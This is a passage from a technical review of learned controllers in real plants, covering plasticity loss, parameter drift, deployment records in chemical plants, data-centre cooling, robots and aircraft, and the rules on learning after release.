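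Liu and Mou suggest that their blending could also help after a sudden change, such as moving a robot to a new environment. A controller on a real plant can blend only by mixing old data with new. After a knee locks, training on data from before the fault would delay recovery, and Domberg and Schildbach's system discards such data.

A controller that learns by reinforcement can still lose plasticity when the plant changes only gradually. Maheshwari and colleagues explain that the task changes even when the plant does not, because an improving policy takes the plant to new states and the predictions of future reward used as training targets keep changing. The ant on the constant floor lost its ability to walk under these conditions. Liu and Mou's experiments used images and text, where the network's outputs do not affect its training data. Their result therefore removes slow wear in the plant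 as a reason to expect loss of plasticity, but not the changes caused by the controller's own learning.

### Why a classical adaptive law does not lose plasticity

Under the standard adaptive law, dθ/dt = −γ e φ, the same error e and signal φ change the parameter θ as fast after ten years as on the first day, whatever the parameter's present value. The law therefore doesn't lose its ability to change the parameter, although it can change it in a harmful direction.

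A network has no such guarantee. Suppose we take the one-state plant with a = 1 and the policy u = −3x, and add a single unit that supplies an extra correction of −v max(0, x − c), where v and c are adjustable weights. If earlier training has moved c to 5 and a steady disturbance of 8 now holds x at 4, the unit's output is zero, and so is the gradient for both weights. Neither weight changes, even though the deviation is large and permanent. Under the adaptive law dk/dt = x², the same deviation would raise k at a rate of 16.

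Weight growth appears in both accounts, and the logged data from the ant on the constant floor look much like those from a drifting adaptive law, though the resemblance weakens on closer inspection. The conditions stayed the same, the parameters kept growing, and performance collapsed after a long period of good results.

| | Parameter drift in an adaptive law | Weight growth in a network |
|---|---|---|
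| What drives it | Noise, disturbance or modelling error that does not average out | Not established |
| What it damages | The stability of the loop, even if adaptation then stops | Further learning; a copy saved before the collapse still works |
| Effect of varied signals | Usually prevents it | Did not protect the ant, which was walking and restarting all the time |
| Effect of pulling parameters back | Bounds them but worsens tracking | Reduced the ant's decline but limited how well it walked |

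Varied signals provide the excitation that protects an adaptive law, but Grieco and colleagues report that changing conditions make PPO collapse sooner. This difference is the strongest evidence against a common cause.

These studies do not establish a common cause. Dohare and colleagues treat weight growth as one of several changes that accompany the loss of plasticity, and did not measure loop gain or delay margin. The growing weights might also have brought the ant's control loop closer to instability. Testing saved copies of the policy with added delay would show whether they did.

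Classical estimation does have a partial counterpart to loss of plasticity. Some estimators give every measurement equal weight, so each new one counts for less. To estimate a constant, such an estimator uses the rule

estimate ← estimate + (new measurement − estimate)/n

where n is the number of measurements so far. This is ideal if the constant never changes. Suppose that it jumps from 1 to 4 after 10,000 measurements. After another 100, the estimate has only reached 1.03. An estimator with a constant gain of 0.01 would have reached 2.90, although its estimate would always have been noisier.

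In a network with layer normalisation, weight growth can shrink the effective gain in a similar way. Only the direction of the weights into such a layer affects its output. The gradient is proportional to 1/s, where s is the length of the weight vector, so at a fixed learning rate each step turns the vector through an angle proportional to 1/s². Making the weights ten times as long therefore slows learning by a factor of a hundred. The gradient is perpendicular to the weights, so every step of plain gradient descent lengthens them. If the gradient stays about the same size apart from the 1/s factor, s grows as the fourth root of the number of steps, and the angle per step shrinks as one over the square root. A weight penalty stops this growth, which keeps the effective gain from vanishing.

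This calculation describes one idealised layer and does not explain the ant's collapse. The parallel with the estimator is incomplete even where it applies, because the estimator's gain is a single number that the designer can read and reset. In a network, some units may have stopped learning while others still learn quickly, and a network that can no longer learn one task may still learn another.

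The usual classical remedy for a shrinking gain is to discount old data, for instance by 1 per cent per step. The gain then settles at a constant value as long as the data are informative. But if the signals carry no information, the estimator keeps discounting old data with nothing new to replace it, and its gain grows. After 1,000 such steps, the gain is about 23,000 times as large, and the next bit of noise can push the parameter estimates far from their correct values.

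## Records of controllers in service

In published records from operators and developers, learned controllers usually get new weights only when engineers install a new version. The clearest exception is a controller for chillers in buildings, which its developers retrained every day on data from its own operation. Experimental flights have also used controllers that kept learning in the air.

### A distillation column in Japan

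At ENEOS Materials' chemical plant in Yokkaichi, a learned controller sets two valves on a column that purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. It has to keep the column's liquid level steady while recovering as much waste heat as possible. The plant's conventional controllers couldn't do this, so operators adjusted the valves by hand about every 15 minutes. Yokogawa (2023), which supplies the controller, called its adoption the first formal use of reinforcement learning to control a plant directly. The algorithm uses kernel functions instead of a deep neural network, but engineers still have to choose whether to let it change in service.

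Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article that Yokogawa sponsored, describes how ENEOS and Yokogawa introduced the controller. Engineers built a simulator from plant data and trained the controller there. For six months, operators reviewed its recommendations and entered the ones they accepted. The controller then ran the valves directly for 35 days in early 2022 without a manual takeover. It works within rule-based limits, the plant's ordinary alarms and interlocks stay on, and operators can switch it off and return to conventional control. An ENEOS manager said the controller had run for more than four years without problems related to the model.

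In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, plant staff recall that operators phoned several times during those 35 days to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. At the time of the interview, the staff were building another model and planned to go back to the current one if the new one didn't work.

How long any one version has lasted is less clear. In its 2023 announcement, Yokogawa said the same model stayed in use after the plant was modified during a maintenance shutdown, and cited this as evidence of robustness. But Yokogawa's later account describes a new version, revised using operating data, that started in April 2022 after a scheduled shutdown. The two statements may refer to different shutdowns, but the controller's record since January 2022 still covers at least two versions, and the companies have not disclosed how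 many there were.

### Data centres and chillers

*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a system that directly controls cooling in several Google data centres. Every five minutes, neural networks predict how possible combinations of settings would affect energy use and temperature. The system discards combinations whose predicted effects are too uncertain, then picks the one predicted to use the least energy while satisfying the safety constraints. The local controller checks this choice against its own limits. If the constraints are breached, the system automatically switches to a neutral state. Operators can return to the old rules at any time.

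Over nine months, the reported energy saving rose from 12 to about 30 per cent, while the training data grew from roughly 12 million to over 80 million examples. Gamble and Gao attribute the rise to the extra data. That implies retraining, but they don't disclose how often. Their graph plots a trailing twelve-month figure, although the system had run for less than a year. If the early averages included months before direct control began, the figure could have risen without any learning. For example, nine months at a constant 35 per cent, averaged with three earlier months at 12 per cent, gives 29 per cent.

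*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a later project in far more detail. The system controlled the chillers of a university campus and a mixed-use commercial building with an algorithm similar to Google's. Every five minutes, it sampled about 100,000 combinations of 12 settings and scored them with a group of networks. The developers retrained the networks daily on the data collected by then. The weights therefore changed only once a day, and over weeks the system behaved like a very slow weight-updating controller.

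To measure energy savings, Luo and colleagues alternated daily between the learned controller and the building's rule-based one for three months, and compared only hours with similar weather and cooling demand. The learned controller used 9 per cent less energy at one site and 13 per cent less at the other. This design is much stronger than a comparison with past performance, particularly because the team had tuned the rule-based controller beforehand.

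Meta trained its cooling controller in a physics simulator that starts from recorded conditions, rather than letting it learn on a live data centre. Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) explains that a policy learned online might breach service requirements or let servers overheat. Since 2021 the controller has set the airflow at a pilot site, where it cut fan energy by 20 per cent and water use by 4 per cent on average. Meta has since extended the approach to its air-cooled data centres, according to its *Closed-Loop Cooling Explained* (2026). Meta does not disclose in either account how often it retrains the controller or what takes over if the controller fails.

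Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy on a commercial data centre's operating logs, without a simulator or online learning. They then let it run the air-cooling units for a total of 2,000 hours. They report energy savings of 14 to 21 per cent and no safety violations.

### Eleven versions of a dancing robot

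Developers of commercial robots seldom publish a version history, but *From Festival Video to the Stage* (Shehata, 2026) gives one for a Unitree G1 humanoid that performs a Japanese festival dance. The network learns one 43-second routine, and any change to the choreography requires a new training run and a new file. Retraining from an earlier version takes about two hours. Shehata made eleven versions, changing one thing at a time, and tried each on the robot.

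Version 3 earned a lower training reward than version 2 (35.4 against 40.3) but danced better on the real robot. A robot's estimate of its own position drifts over time, and a policy trained without such drift corrected for the false position and wandered sideways. Version 3 was trained with drifting estimates, so it relied on them less. Parameter drift could not have caused the wandering, as an engineer might suspect, because the policy's weights were fixed throughout.

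A second fault came from settings in the installed file, such as the stiffness of each joint. The training software sometimes wrote wrong values for these settings without warning, and the robot trembled and fell even though the network was correct. An engineer comparing a controller with the copy saved at installation therefore has to check these settings as well as the weights.

Public accounts of commercial drones rarely describe the flight controller in this much detail, so the best evidence on drones still comes from laboratory flights such as RAPTOR's.

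| System | Weights during operation | Memory | New versions | Who checks a new version | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENEOS column | Apparently fixed | Not disclosed | At least two; total not disclosed | Engineers; operators also reviewed the first | Conventional control or the previous model |
| Google data centres | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Interval not disclosed | Not disclosed | Neutral state or the old rules |
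| Campus and commercial chillers | Fixed within each day | None described | Daily | Developers, by testing its predictions | The building's rule-based controller |
| Meta data centres | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Unitree G1 dancer | Fixed | A counter for its place in the dance | One for each change of motion | The developer, on the robot | The manufacturer's walking controller |

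### What companies choose to publish

Most of these accounts come from companies that sell or run the systems, and these companies have more reason to publish a success than a failure. An operator that tried a learned controller and then removed it may have left no public record.

The savings are also hard to compare. ENEOS cut steam use by 40 per cent relative to manual control, which is little evidence of how the controller would compare with a good automatic one. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) reports that critics faulted Google's earlier claim of a 40 per cent reduction in cooling energy for lacking peer review and reproducibility. *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings* (2026) warns in its title about trials that cover only part of a building. A good forecast also cannot replace a measured saving, and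 *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) finds that researchers rarely connect the two.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count Google's data-centre cooling as confirmed reinforcement learning, because the system might use predictive control instead. For drift, the type of controller matters less than whether its networks are updated, and on what data.

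None of the companies has published a history of its controller's weights or loop gain, so their records can show that a controller kept working but not whether it was getting closer to instability. The dancing robot's weights are fixed and cannot drift, and the same is apparently true of the ENEOS controller. Outsiders cannot tell whether the weights in Google's system could drift.

### Retraining as a slow feedback loop

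When engineers retrain a controller on its own data, each version determines what the next can learn. Luo and colleagues encountered a form of this problem at the start. Their historical data came from the rule-based controller, which kept many settings constant. Networks trained on these data often predicted energy use accurately from the other measurements alone, which made them useless for choosing settings.

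Errors of this kind can grow from one release to the next. Take the plant

x_{t+1} = a x_t + b u_t + noise

with a = b = 1 and the controller u = −kx. At each release, engineers fit a to the latest data, then choose k to bring the predicted deviation to zero in one step. They can't fit b as well, because the data cannot separate it from a while k is constant. Suppose they use an old value instead, b̂ = 0.4.

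The data reveal only that each step multiplies x by a − bk. The engineers' estimate is therefore â = a − bk + b̂k, and their new gain is â/b̂. The ideal gain is a/b, and subtracting it from both the old and the new gain gives

new gain error = (1 − b/b̂) × old gain error

With b̂ = 0.4, the factor is −1.5, so each release moves the gain past its ideal value to a point 1.5 times as far away on the other side.

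| Release | Gain k | Multiplier of x per step | Mean squared deviation (noise variance 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.01 |
| 1 | 1.15 | −0.15 | 1.02 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.23 | 1.05 |
| 3 | 1.34 | −0.34 | 1.13 |
| 4 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 1.34 |
| 5 | 1.76 | −0.76 | 2.36 |
| 6 | −0.14 | 1.14 | Grows without limit |

Every model in the table fits its own data as well as the noise allows, so all of them would pass a check on prediction accuracy. The procedure amounts to an adaptive law that takes one step per release with a gain of b/b̂. It is unstable whenever b̂ is less than half the true value b or has the wrong sign. Training each version from scratch would not help, because the error passes from one version to the next through the data rather than the weights.

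The classical remedy is excitation, in which the controller adds small random changes to its input. The engineers can then estimate b too and correct the gain in one release. For this purpose, Luo and colleagues' controller sometimes chose settings with uncertain effects, and the team preferred the resulting data to the old logs. They also checked whether each model's predictions changed with a setting in the way cooling experts expected. In the example, that check would have caught the wrong b̂ before the first release.

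Retraining on all past data also slows the response to a real change, because the old data outweigh the new. For example, cleaning a chiller's heat exchanger suddenly raises its efficiency, but the model may keep predicting the old efficiency for weeks.

### Fresh versions against old ones

Engineers can detect a decline like the one in the table by keeping an old version in service on part of the work. Release 4's mean squared deviation is 19 per cent higher than release 3's but 33 per cent higher than the original's, so comparing it only with release 3 would understate the decline. Luo and colleagues considered it infeasible to run two learned controllers side by side during their trial, because each would have needed a long run in varied conditions. The savings in their trial grew over the three months, but they could not tell how much of the growth came from learning and how much from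 software fixes and cooler weather.

The best published comparison comes from video streaming, where the controller chooses the quality of each short chunk of video and the plant is the viewer's internet connection. In *Learning in situ*, Yan, Ayers and colleagues (2019) streamed live television to tens of thousands of people and randomly assigned each session to an algorithm. Their own algorithm combined a classical controller with a neural network trained on data from the service to predict the connection's behaviour.

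The team retrained this network every day on random samples from the previous two weeks and kept another version that they never retrained. Dietmüller, Jacob and Vanbever (2024), in *On Sample Selection for Continual Learning*, compared the two over almost 900 days. Daily retraining improved image quality by only 0.17 per cent. It reduced the share of time that video spent stalled by about 4 per cent on average, but in some months the retrained version stalled half as much as the old one, and in other months twice as much.

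Dietmüller and colleagues blame the random sampling. Most sessions are alike, so random samples contain few of the rare conditions that cause stalls. Their own method keeps the samples that least resemble the rest, and retrains only when the collection has changed enough. Over nine months it retrained seven times. It stalled 14 per cent less than the version that was never retrained, but its image quality was 0.13 per cent lower.

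Another method kept the samples on which several models disagreed most. This helped at first, but performance later declined because noisy samples also cause disagreement, and they gradually filled the training set. This resembles parameter drift, except that the noise accumulates in a data set instead of a parameter.

These results show that a fixed version can keep working well for more than two years in a changing environment, and that frequent retraining is not necessarily better. They don't settle whether such controllers are stable, because a video stream can stall but can't fall over as a physical system can.

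### Neural networks that learned in flight

NASA has flown a weight-updating controller in the strict sense. *Neural Network-based Flight Control Systems* (2022) traces the Intelligent Flight Control System programme to the 1990s. In its first phase, engineers worked on an indirect design, based on estimated models of the aircraft. According to *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (2026), they chose not to make full use of those models in flight.

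The second phase flew a direct design on a modified F-15 fighter from 2006 to 2008. Dynamic inversion used a fixed model of the aircraft to calculate the control inputs that should produce the desired motion. A neural network learned during flight to correct the remaining error. The network noticeably improved pitch control in flight when engineers used software to simulate damage to the aircraft.

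The programme also exposed the design's complexity and its unpredictable behaviour under unexpected faults, both serious concerns in an aircraft with a pilot on board. In 2009 NASA began another programme to look for simpler adaptive methods that engineers could verify to the standard of safety-critical software.

More recently, researchers at the German Aerospace Center and Delft University of Technology tested a learning controller on a Cessna Citation II, a small passenger jet. In *Verification & Validation (V&V) of Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control*, Konatala, Müller and colleagues (2024) call these flights the first demonstration of online reinforcement learning in the automatic flight control of an aircraft in its certification class. According to *Flight Testing Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control Laws*, the controller fits a local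 linear model of the aircraft during flight and learns to minimise a quadratic cost, much as Li and van Kampen's simulated controller does.

With a linear model and a quadratic cost, the best achievable cost is a quadratic function of the state, so the controller can learn a modest number of coefficients instead of the weights of a deep network. This keeps it closer to the designs that classical theory covers. The flights are good evidence that such a controller can work on a real aircraft, but a short test flight with deliberate manoeuvres provides plenty of excitation and little time for drift.

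### The X-15 accident

The best-known accident involving an adaptive controller happened on 15 November 1967, when an X-15 rocket plane broke up in flight and killed its pilot, Michael Adams. Its controller, the Honeywell MH-96, raised its gain until the control surfaces began to oscillate slightly, then held the gain near that level. It contained no neural network. Control surfaces have little effect in very thin air, so the gain climbed to its maximum near the top of the flight and had to come down during the descent.

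During the climb, an electrical disturbance degraded the controls. Near the top, the aircraft drifted off its heading and then entered a spin at about five times the speed of sound. Adams got out of the spin, but the aircraft began to oscillate in pitch as the air thickened. The controller did not reduce its gain enough, and the growing loads tore the airframe apart.

NASA's accident board attributed the loss of control to distraction, a misread instrument and possibly vertigo, with the electrical disturbance adding to the pilot's workload. Control engineers have paid more attention to the oscillation after the spin. In 2010 Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky simulated the flight and argued that an adaptive law with a Lyapunov-based stability proof could have kept the aircraft under control. The two accounts are compatible because the board's mainly explains why the spin began, while the engineers'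 explains why the aircraft did not survive after the spin ended. Nguyen describes adaptive instability as a contributing cause, which is consistent with both.

The accident was much closer to high-gain instability than to parameter drift, which it is sometimes cited as a warning about. The gain was high for a good reason and failed to come down when the plant changed during a flight of a few minutes, whereas drift would have raised it slowly over a long, quiet run.

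### Rules on learning after release

The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, allows high-risk systems to keep learning in service under certain conditions. Article 43 requires a new conformity assessment, the formal check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements, after any "substantial modification". Changes from continued learning are exempt if the provider determined them in advance and documented them for the first assessment. Article 15 requires providers to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops in which biased outputs influence the system's later inputs.

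For a controller like the one in the chiller trials, a provider could document in advance which data each retraining will use, which tests a new version must pass and how far its behaviour may change. Limits on measured behaviour, such as the delay margin, would work better than limits on individual weights, which are a poor guide to a network's loop gain.

Many industrial controllers may fall outside these duties. The Act's high-risk category includes safety components of critical digital infrastructure and of electricity, heat, gas and water supply. A cooling controller that only saves energy is arguably not a safety component if separate alarms and limits protect the servers. The Act also leaves aircraft mostly to aviation law.

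Aviation regulators have so far concentrated on systems that stop learning before approval. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning covers models trained offline and excludes online learning. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap distinguishes "learned" AI, which is fixed once trained, from "learning" AI, which continues to change in operation. An applicant can thoroughly test a fixed network, but has to show that one that keeps learning is safe with every set of weights it might reach.

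Such rules favour fixed weights and occasional releases, but they can't explain all the choices in these records. Google, Meta and ENEOS began using their controllers before the EU adopted the Act, and Meta said it trained offline because of the risk to its own servers.

History-conditioned controllers also fall on the easier side of the distinction between learned and learning systems, because their weights are fixed. But a regulator who tests such a controller only from a cleared memory would miss how it behaves after a week of steady running.
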